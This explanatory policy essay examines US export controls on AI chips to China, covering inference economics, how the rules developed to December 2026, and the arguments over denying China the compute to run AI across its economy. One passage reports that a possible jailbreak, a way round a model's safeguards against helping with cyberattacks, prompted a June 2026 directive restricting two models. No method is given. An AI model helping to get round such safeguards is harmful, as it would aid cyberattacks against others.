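# Should the United States Try to Stop China Running AI Across Its Economy?

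## What inference is, and how US limits on chips came to affect it

Since October 2022 the United States has limited how many advanced AI chips China can buy. It uses export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. Officials have mostly justified the limits on military grounds, and much of the debate has been about which country will build the most capable AI models. But a country also needs chips to run the models it already has for all the people and firms that want to use them, whether to answer customers, read medical scans, write software or schedule deliveries. Some Americans want the limits to hold back this everyday use in China too. Others consider such a policy unworkable, too costly, dangerous or wrong, and some would rather sell China the chips.

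### Building a model and running one

The models behind today's chatbots consist of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining those numbers with a piece of text. Training sets the parameters. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this on thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do a task. Both use computing power, or compute, which depends on how many chips are available and how good they are.

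A model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In each round, the model relates the latest token to everything earlier in the conversation and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system then picks one and adds it to the text. An answer of 600 words takes about 800 rounds.

For every token it reads, the model computes two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value". When it processes a later token, it uses the key to check whether the earlier token is relevant and, if so, takes information from the value. Neither list changes once computed, so the system stores both in what engineers call the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to redo the arithmetic for the whole conversation with each new token, which would be far too slow. But in every round the chip has to fetch the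 whole cache from memory, along with the model's parameters, and the cache grows with each token.

Generating one new token for one user with a model of 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, requires about 140 billion arithmetic operations. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, can do those in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Fetching the 70 gigabytes of parameters from memory takes about 21 thousandths of a second, some 300 times as long, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Analysts often express other chips' arithmetic speed in "H100-equivalents".

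Operators close much of this gap by serving many users together, reading the parameters once for all of them. But each conversation has its own cache, which must be read separately. A typical model of this size stores around a third of a megabyte per token, so the cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up 3.3 gigabytes. Reading it takes about a thousandth of a second for each new token, more than ten times as long as the arithmetic. The caches for a hundred such conversations would fill four H100s. Memory therefore limits both how quickly a chip answers and how many people it can serve, so the most important part for inference is often the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processor.

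The relative importance of arithmetic speed and memory depends on the task. When a user submits a long document, the chip can process all its tokens at once, and that stage depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Many newer models have compact caches or use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the chip reads less from memory. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic speed, as well as on fast links between chips. Still, a chip with weak arithmetic and good memory is poorly suited to building a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) but quite well suited to running it.

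A developer trains a model once, however many people use it, but inference requires more tokens for each additional user and task. Suppose one chip produces 2,000 tokens a second across everyone it serves, or about 170 million a day. If 100 million people each use 20,000 tokens a day, about 12,000 chips running constantly can supply them. If the same people hand long jobs to agents, programs in which a model works through many steps by itself, and each person's agents use 2 million tokens a day, they need about 1.2 million chips. These are round figures for illustration, and better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed per token. But they illustrate how diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, public services and households, makes chips a continuing need that grows with use, like electricity. China's government is promoting diffusion under its AI Plus plan.

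Training and inference overlap. Developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, and each attempt is inference. They also use inference when they run agents to write their code. A shortage of chips for inference therefore also limits some of a country's AI research.

### What the limits could be for

American policy could have any of three aims: to slow China's development of frontier models, to keep AI computing power from China's armed forces, or to limit ordinary economic use of AI by leaving China too little compute to run it widely. The third is called inference denial. The same person will often switch between these aims without saying so.

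The aims require controls of very different scope. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of good chips working together, so a government can do much to hinder it by preventing large clusters from forming. An army may need only a small share of its country's chips for many of its purposes, so the military aim depends on who gets particular machines. To hold back a whole economy, Washington would have to limit the total compute available to China from every source, including imports, domestic factories, smuggling and data centres abroad.

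US officials justify the controls by citing military uses and advanced AI, and hardly mention shops or hospitals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the long-term trend as an effort to limit the compute Chinese companies can use to develop *and deploy* frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. This is an outside interpretation, and no official adopted it as a goal, but it does describe the rules' effect. The same chip can train a model, guide a drone or run a hospital's booking system, so withholding it to prevent one use makes it unavailable for the others too.

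An effect on China's economy can thus be the goal of a control or a side effect of it, and people's views on exemptions depend on which they think it is. Those who regard the loss to Chinese hospitals as an unwanted side effect will welcome exemptions that reduce it, as long as these don't also allow the uses the control is meant to stop, while those who regard the loss as the goal will think every exemption weakens the control.

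### What the government can restrict

Washington can restrict four things, and each affects inference differently. Restricting chips has the most direct effect. According to *Beyond Chips*, a review by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, American companies' chips supplied 96% of the world's AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia's alone supplying 67%. Restricting chipmaking equipment works more slowly, since it limits what China can produce for itself in later years. By the institute's figures, the United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89% of the value added in the equipment market, so an American rule on equipment needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation or has to override their objections.

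Remote access means renting chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. A Chinese firm can train or run a model in Malaysia and send only the results home, so it can get around a limit on chips that doesn't cover renting. Unlike the other limits, barring Chinese users from American models takes no compute away from them. A Chinese factory that cannot use an American model can turn to one of the strong open-weight models that Chinese developers publish, which anyone with enough chips can download and run.

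### From the first rules to the H200

The Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 and strengthened them on 17 October 2023. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, said they responded to threats to national security and covered chips "critical for military advantage". The rules restricted chips mainly by arithmetic speed, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip does per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles.

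Nvidia designed the H20 specifically to meet the US limits on chips for China, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). The company cut the chip's arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's but gave it faster memory than the H100 has.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (TPP) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Memory size (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 80 |
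| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 96 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 141 |

The H20 was a serious handicap for training frontier models, but it could perform comparably to the H100 at producing tokens, a task limited mostly by how fast the chip can read from memory. The controls of 2022 and 2023 therefore restricted training models much more than running them, whether or not US officials intended this.

BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls in December 2024. The stated purposes were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair China's semiconductor industry, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The controls covered HBM sold as a component, which Chinese chipmakers need for their own processors, but not the memory already built into the H20.

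In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, sorted countries into tiers, and capped how many chips most of them could buy. It also placed export controls on the weights, or parameters, of certain AI models. China already faced a near-ban on advanced chips, so the rule mattered there mainly because limiting sales to other countries would leave fewer chips to smuggle into China or rent to Chinese companies. American industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and no replacement followed for a year and a half.

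In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20 to China by imposing a licence requirement, which also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or its speed of connection to other chips. This was the first time the limits fell directly on a chip whose main attraction was inference. The administration let sales resume three months later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, also agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from the company's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

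President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and beats it by over 40% in memory speed. BIS wrote this into a rule that the government published on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption that Commerce would refuse a licence with a review of each case, under conditions that Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out:

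- Sales to China must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity that the seller ships to American customers for use at home.
- Buyers must follow export-compliance procedures, including screening requirements.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to China.

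None of these conditions limits Chinese buyers to civilian inference or forbids them to train models. The cap depends on American purchases rather than any judgement of how much compute China should have, so it rises automatically as American companies buy more. A government trying to deny China inference would probably not have chosen such a cap. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the rule by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

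From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosure reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). But approval did not guarantee delivery. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing restricts their import to push its companies towards domestic processors.

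### The June 2026 directive on models

On the evening of 12 June 2026 BIS directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time and withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call it the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model and not to the chips that train it. (The Diffusion Rule had provided for such controls, but the government never enforced them.)

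Commerce had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by the time Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article on 1 July. They report no such reversal for Mythos 5, and they say the administration extended the restrictions to GPT-5.6, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The directive would have been a strange way to target China's economy, since it covered every foreign national, including engineers at American laboratories, and its stated reason was hacking. But it showed that Washington is willing to cut off the use of a model overnight, and not only the hardware it runs on.

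### The position in December 2026

The rules changed again in November, during a scandal at Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China; Beijing denies that she is a spy. The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that the US government suspects of passing some to China. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, stood in for Huang. On 17 November she told investors, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s and its other licensed chips of that generation to China. On 23 November, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, while an inquiry by independent directors continues.

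Nvidia itself chose to stop selling the H200 to China, since the January rule still allows it to apply for licences. Only the company's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue.

Commerce also acted on the renting of advanced chips, through an interim rule on remote access that BIS (2026) confirmed in a press release dated 15 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, and its stated aim is to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The press release says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its publication. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the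 government.

The rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. That is the processing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, because Commerce sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Chips for companies headquartered in America are exempt on certain conditions. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion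 Rule, including its category for model weights.

The threshold does not distinguish training from inference. News reports describe the rule as a step towards denying Chinese firms the clusters that could train advanced models, but 750 chips is far fewer than a modern training cluster uses, and enough to serve a business with a great many customers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* quotes Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China". However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos to shoppers and viewers. This deliberate exemption for a very common economic use is hard to reconcile with a wish to deny AI to the Chinese economy in general.

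The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer, and it had supported a bill to give it power over such rentals, as WilmerHale points out. A company challenging the rule could argue that BIS lacks the authority to impose it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

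That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House. It is one of four bills on chips before Congress, and the other three are close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to put those three into the annual defence authorization bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to agree. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century.

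The AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it includes provisions against remote access. As Eastland describes it, the ban would not cover the H200, which belongs to the generation before Blackwell. The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad, to catch smuggling. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. It would require the administration to negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on their companies whether or not they agree. An earlier draft would have forbidden firms such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but after a late change they would need American permission instead.

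Of the three, the Match Act matters most for ordinary economic use in the long run, because it bears on how many chips of any grade China can make. The Overwatch Act focuses on the best chips, so it more closely fits the aim of slowing frontier models, although Blackwells are also much better than H200s at running those models.

The White House has signalled support for some of these measures, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*, but Trump has favoured a more lenient approach and has said only that China should not have the most advanced chips. His cabinet is divided: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio have sought to curb China's access to chips, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw merit in Huang's argument for keeping Chinese firms dependent on American ones. Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17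 December, and Trump will host the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the G20 summit in Miami the same month.

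## The case for limiting all of China's computing power

Most people who want tighter limits on China's chips support limiting the country's total compute for some combination of four reasons. They argue that inference now improves models as well as serving users, and that chips move easily from one use to another, so some of those allowed for harmless uses will be diverted. They also argue that a country's gains from AI depend on how much of it the country can run, and that the next few years will matter far more than later ones. Someone who accepts the first two claims may still doubt the others. Hardly any of these people say their goal is to keep AI out of Chinese offices and hospitals.

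### How running a model helps to build the next one

Somala, a former employee of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), makes the fullest argument that the computing power used to run AI also speeds up its development, in the 2025 article *Ban the H20*. He wrote that American controls rested on the belief that progress came mainly from larger training runs, and he pointed to newer sources. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better when they have more compute for it. Developers can train the next model on the resulting text, called synthetic data, and the stronger model then writes better data. Developers have also begun to use agents for AI research, where the agents propose designs, run experiments and build on the results. A laboratory with more inference compute can run more of these agents at once, so Somala thinks that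 even a small early advantage could grow into a decisive one.

If he is right, the early controls left a serious gap by not covering the H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion by April 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. U.S. officials had written the rules when inference played little part in frontier development.

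Somala's argument depends on serving users and improving models competing for the same machines, and some evidence for this comes from inside a Chinese laboratory. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit in Beijing in January 2026 that America's compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin was describing only one company, and he gave no figures for the split.

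This is a good reason to count a laboratory's inference chips as part of its research capacity. It is a much weaker reason to count the chips serving a shop in Chengdu that uses a model to schedule deliveries, since the shop's requests do little to improve anyone's next model. The distinction between building and running models has blurred but still exists. As Leicht pointed out in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* (2025), a country that could import only H20s would still lack the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. The argument therefore extends to the shop's chips only if chips are interchangeable between the two uses.

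### Why a chip for office software might count

Suppose a Chinese cloud company owns 1,000 chips and uses 600 to run office software and 400 to develop models. It imports 300 more of similar speed on the condition that they do only office work, and it complies. It can now move 300 of its old chips from office work to model development, raising the number used there from 400 to 700. The imports have added as much to model development as they could have if the company had used them for it directly.

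The seller could not check the promise anyway, because American companies lose control over AI chips at the point of sale, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reaches the same conclusion about chips inside China, which their owners can quietly redirect or share. Imported chips also leave Huawei's "less needed inside China", as *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) puts it, so Chinese firms can use Huawei chips in overseas data centres. CFR concludes that Washington should deny China all AI chips. Leicht, who mostly reconstructs the case for selling, considers the strongest objection to be that each H20 China imports frees a comparable Huawei chip for export, where it competes with American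 products.

Twenty former officials and policy specialists went further in a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published. They wrote that the line between optimising an online marketplace and optimising military logistics "does not exist in the Chinese system". This claim about Chinese institutions needs evidence about what the army obtains from civilian firms. The interchangeability argument does not need that evidence, because it would hold for a cloud company in any country.

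In November 2025, for example, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company put its own needs ahead of renting out chips when supply was short, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise have grown faster (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). Six months later its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that Tencent had "paid the price" for favouring internal services over the cloud business. According to KrASIA's *Tencent is putting AI into everything but when will it pay off* (2026), the company's Hunyuan model, chatbot, advertising, games and agents for WeChat all compete for the same pool of chips.

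So a chip does move between uses, at least within a company. But Tencent's case is a problem for anyone who wants a general shortage in order to slow model-building or the army. The company had enough chips for its model, while businesses that wanted to rent chips went without. If companies and the state protect the uses they value most, each chip that Washington withholds deprives China of its least valued use, which will usually be commercial. The pattern isn't uniform, since by Lin's account customers crowded out research at Alibaba. But an army with first claim on a nation's chips would presumably be among the last to run short. A limit on total compute therefore looks better suited to holding back office software than to the purposes people usually give for it.

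Chips are also not perfect substitutes for one another. Somala himself cites An Lin, an Alibaba Cloud researcher, who said that many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters are really unconnected chips in different places. Taking office work off those chips won't produce a training cluster, but it could give a laboratory more inference for synthetic data. On this point, then, the interchangeability argument depends on the earlier claim about progress.

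A broader worry is that the same argument would justify restricting much more than AI chips. A new power station for a hospital frees electricity for a data centre, and an ordinary processor in a bank frees another for a laboratory. Leicht notes that a Chinese observer could reasonably expect the United States to restrict electrical equipment or access to American models over the internet next, since they too help AI spread through the economy. The best answer is that supplying more of something only frees some for other uses if it is scarce. China is not short of electricity, since it added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, according to City Journal. The same applies to ordinary processors as long as China can get as many as it wants. It can't get as many AI chips as it wants, which is why *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee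 by a former National Security Council official, calls compute China's "principal chokepoint".

That answer keeps the argument from leading to absurd conclusions, but it also shows that AI chips stand out because they are scarce and the United States controls their supply, not because they are interchangeable. The same reasoning applies to anything else that meets both tests. High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools already do. So does the use of American models, because a firm in Shanghai that sends its work to a model in Virginia frees up a chip at home. On this reasoning, the exemption for recommender systems in November's remote-access rule looks like a clear mistake, since a company that rents chips abroad to recommend videos can use its domestic ones for other work. The principle sets no limit of its own, so its supporters have to base one on what the United States can enforce and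 what it is willing to give up.

### Ten times as many AI workers

The harm discussed so far comes from what a freed chip might do in a laboratory or an army. Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, gave a reason to care about AI in shops and offices as well. He expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones during 2025, but argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that this would matter less than people feared. He thought China's shortage of chips would leave it like a company with one production line, which can make a flagship product but can't make enough to supply a market, spread its fixed costs or try out new product lines.

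He asked readers to think of AI systems as virtual employees. The number a country can employ depends on its compute, so with roughly ten times China's compute America could field proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. The extra output and innovation would then add to the country's power over time. (A chart in the same RAND piece gives the two countries 77% and 12% of capacity, a ratio of a little over six.)

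On this view, controls should be judged more by how many chips China has altogether than by the quality of any one model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited an estimate that unrestricted sales would bring China more than 2 million chips in a year and cut America's advantage in installed compute from over tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) want the rules to focus more on protecting America's lead in total compute than on keeping the chips sold to China a generation behind. This approach is compatible with selling China some chips.

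In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its chair, John Moolenaar, asked Commerce to hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. Under that cap, American firms could sell chips slightly better than those China mass-produces, to keep Chinese buyers dependent. The cap would cover computing power that China produces or imports, but not what it rents. Chinese customers could rent chips of the permitted grade from American cloud companies, provided that each job was logged and that military users and frontier training were barred. The logs would keep the rented chips from being used for forbidden work, but if chips are interchangeable, each rented hour would still free an hour on a machine in China for that work.

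Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Chinese ones and so stands to gain from the limits it recommends, takes a related view in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. The paper divides the contest between America and China into four fronts: the intelligence of the best models, adoption at home, distribution around the world, and resilience, meaning political stability while the economy changes. It puts intelligence first, whereas Heim played it down. But it also warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by spreading them faster through its economy and security services and selling them cheaply abroad. Since compute is essential on every front, Anthropic's recommendations come close to a limit on China's total computing power: tighter rules on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment.

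Heim's arithmetic holds only if the benefits of AI rise in proportion to the number of chips, which is doubtful. A country short of compute will presumably use it for the most valuable purposes first, so with a tenth of the chips it should get more than a tenth of the gains. Basic use also takes little compute. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could let DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported having.

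The shortage affects agents most, because they use so many more tokens, and there are signs of this already. A 2026 Asia Society essay reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their previous daily level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. Heim's tenfold gap matters a great deal if most of the economic value turns out to come from long tasks done by agents. But China could still get much of the value with far fewer chips if most of it comes from simpler help given to very many people.

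### Thirty times the efficiency, a fifteenth of the hardware

Somala stressed that China might make up for fewer chips with better software. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1 and performed competitively. If controls left China with one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, but its firms were 30 times as efficient, China would run twice as much inference.

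The division is correct, but the figure of 30 is poorly supported. The ratio of 27 matches the gap between the two companies' list prices at the time, which were $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $2.19 for R1. Prices include the seller's margin, and OpenAI could charge a large one because o1 had few rivals then. The figure also compares one Chinese model with one expensive American model, which is weak evidence about the average efficiency of all the models running in the two countries.

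Such a gain may not last. Much of DeepSeek's saving came from using only part of the model for each token and from shrinking the cache, by over 90% according to Somala. DeepSeek published its methods, and American firms can use them on their own, more numerous chips. If they adopted enough of these methods to cut China's efficiency advantage from 30-fold to 15-fold, the two countries would run equal amounts of inference. At threefold, China would run a fifth as much as America. With no advantage, it would run a fifteenth as much, in line with the hardware gap.

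A reader raised this question beneath Somala's article, which gives part of an answer by noting that Chinese laboratories could keep future breakthroughs to themselves. That has become more plausible, since Anthropic reports that they now tend to keep their best models private. Lin gave another reason to expect Chinese firms to stay ahead on efficiency, which is that a company with few chips has to design its software and hardware to fit each other, while a company with plenty has little incentive to do so. Anthropic replies that algorithmic improvements are "a function and a multiplier of compute", because finding them takes experiments and experiments take chips. Both effects are probably real. But even if Chinese firms kept their advances secret, they would have to keep improving faster than rivals who have many more chips to experiment with, and a permanent 30-fold advantage seems very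 unlikely.

Somala's case for tighter controls is stronger if his own figure, a 30-fold Chinese advantage in efficiency, is wrong. If that advantage lasted, America would need 300 times as much hardware as China to limit it to a tenth as much inference, and no one proposes anything close to that. A 15-fold gap in hardware would be a serious handicap for China if the advantage faded.

### Why a temporary shortage might have lasting effects

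China is building its own chip industry and will not always be short of chips. Leicht expects any gap that American chips might fill to last "a few transient years". Anyone who wants to withhold American chips therefore needs a reason to think those years matter more than others.

Anthropic's reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The company says its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and it expects systems with transformative effects by 2028. It estimates that American models lead the best Chinese ones by several months or more. If Washington closes the loopholes and stops Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models, Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months, in which case China would not match 2028's American models until 2029 or 2030. The company also expects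 such a lead to make it easier to work with China on safety.

Limits are more urgent because chips stay in use while AI improves. City Journal noted in autumn 2025 that the length of the tasks AI can do alone was doubling every four to seven months, so a chip that ran chatbots that year would soon be doing far more valuable work. Chips also stay useful for inference longer than for training. Somala inferred that controls on inference chips take longer to have an effect than the one or two years he allowed for controls in general, and that Washington had to act before inference became the main use of compute.

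Supporters have given three reasons why the effects would outlast the shortage. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that the first nation to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". If so, the loser would never recover. A year later the company described a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, which is more plausible but gives less reason to think that a delay would be permanent. It now argued that a lead builds on itself, because more compute yields better algorithms, better models help to build their successors, and a leading country attracts customers, allies and talent. Asia Society's essay makes the more ordinary argument that a shortage in China gives American chips and software time to establish themselves in other countries' markets.

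These mechanisms fit frontier research and exports better than they fit the domestic economy. A Chinese factory that gets good agents in 2030 instead of 2028 loses two years of savings, but by then it can buy cheaper, better agents and copy what worked for earlier users. The loss becomes permanent only if foreign competitors use the two years to take its customers, or if the early gains compound in some other way. How likely that is depends heavily on how fast AI improves and how soon firms can use it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, a 2026 commentary on the chip controls, states the condition in its title. Someone who expects slower change can accept the rest of the argument and still conclude that a few years of shortage would achieve little.

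### Who wants China to grow more slowly

Some people do openly advocate slowing China's growth. *Speed Up America, Slow Down China, or Both?* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, argues for both. It calls for America to "throw sand in the gears" of China's system of innovation and production through measures such as keeping Chinese firms off American stock markets, limiting investment and ending most scientific collaboration. Although ITIF is the clearest supporter of slowing China's growth, it is wary of export controls, which it thinks too often cost American firms sales while China makes the technology itself or buys it elsewhere.

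Most supporters of limiting China's computing power say they do not aim to slow its economy. Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official who signed the 2025 letter on the H20, gave her reasons in a 2023 written debate, Kerry, Lovely and colleagues' *Is US security dependent on limiting China's economic growth?* She argued that America should target China's military and technological capabilities and its coercive trade practices, and should not hold back for fear of slowing China's growth. But she thought that making slower growth the goal would invite blame for problems Beijing had caused and tempt Washington to relax whenever China's economy weakened. Her opponent, Cameron Kerry, wrote that a strategy of keeping China down would be "reckless and destined to fail".

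Feith's testimony supports Tobin's position. He wants Congress to deny China the chips, cloud access, chipmaking tools and stolen model capabilities "it needs to overtake us", arguing that AI improves precision warfare and strengthens a state's power to track and coerce individuals. Anthropic says its concern is the CCP and that it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. Of the proposals here, Moolenaar's 10% ceiling would come closest in practice to denying China the computing power to run AI, but his stated purpose is to limit China's advanced AI.

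Tobin's distinction holds up well for people who worry about frontier models or the army. They would not object to Chinese hospitals having all the AI they wanted if this freed no chips for other work. The distinction is much harder to maintain alongside Heim's argument. Heim recommends that America use its own compute to transform its economy, and he never proposes to impoverish China. But if America's advantage lies in having ten times as many AI workers, a control that preserves that ratio works by leaving Chinese drug companies and logistics firms with fewer AI workers, whether or not anyone intends to harm them. Leicht expects Beijing to see it that way, because China plans to use AI in every business and would regard a limit on running AI as a limit on its economy.

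## The case for limiting only the most advanced and military AI

The Biden administration, which wrote the first chip controls, denied throughout its term that it wanted to hold back China's economy. Its officials said America would strictly guard a short list of dangerous technologies and continue ordinary trade in everything else. People who still hold this view may worry as much as anyone about Chinese frontier models or the Chinese army, but unlike supporters of a total limit, they would rather not restrict the chips that run models for factories, shops and hospitals.

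### What the Biden administration said it was doing

The Biden administration stated this principle before it introduced the controls. In a May 2022 speech as secretary of state, *The (Biden) Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China*, Blinken (2022) said the United States did not seek to stop China or any other country from growing its economy. Two of his colleagues repeated the point in April 2023, six months after the first rules. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, Yellen said that America did not design its security measures to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) used the slogan by which the policy became known, "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. He promised that the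 controls would "remain narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance" and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade".

These are statements about purpose. Yellen admitted that the measures might have economic effects, so the doctrine does not rule out harm to Chinese businesses. It constrains policy through her further commitment to scope each measure narrowly and limit its spillover into other areas. By that standard, a government choosing between two rules that protected it equally well would have to choose the one that did less harm to Chinese civilians.

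A year later in Beijing, Steve Inskeep of NPR pointed out to Blinken that the most sensitive technology was also central to economic growth, and asked whether the United States was "inevitably also choking off China". Blinken (2024), in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken With Steve Inskeep of NPR*, answered that the vast majority of chips were still available, and mentioned a new Huawei laptop with an Intel processor. This was a fair answer about laptops, but it did not address Chinese firms that wanted to run large models. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel sell such chips to Huawei.

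That spring, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo offered a more practical rule, according to *US should not delink from China* (Hammer, 2024). She did not want to stop American companies selling China anything readily available around the world, but she would withhold the "crown jewels", the most sophisticated AI, chips and chipmaking equipment. But this rule would also make AI more expensive for ordinary customers, because the most sophisticated chips are the cheapest way to run it.

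### Where the administration went further

Three weeks before the first controls, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, abandoned the older "sliding scale" policy of keeping a couple of generations ahead of rivals. He said America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, which nearly every modern industry uses. A government can confine itself to a few technologies, but if it seeks the largest possible lead in one that the whole economy depends on, it is hard to avoid slowing a rival's growth.

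Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in his 2026 essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the "small yard" of restricted technologies grew to take in whole supply chains. His example is the October 2022 threshold for "advanced" factories, which officials set at the 16/14-nanometre generation when leading chipmakers were already working at 7 and 5. The December 2024 rules on high-bandwidth memory went further, since one of their declared aims was to impair China's own semiconductor industry, as Squire Patton Boggs reported. The United States justified this on security grounds too, but a weaker Chinese chip industry makes fewer chips for everyone, including the civilian users whom officials said they were not targeting.

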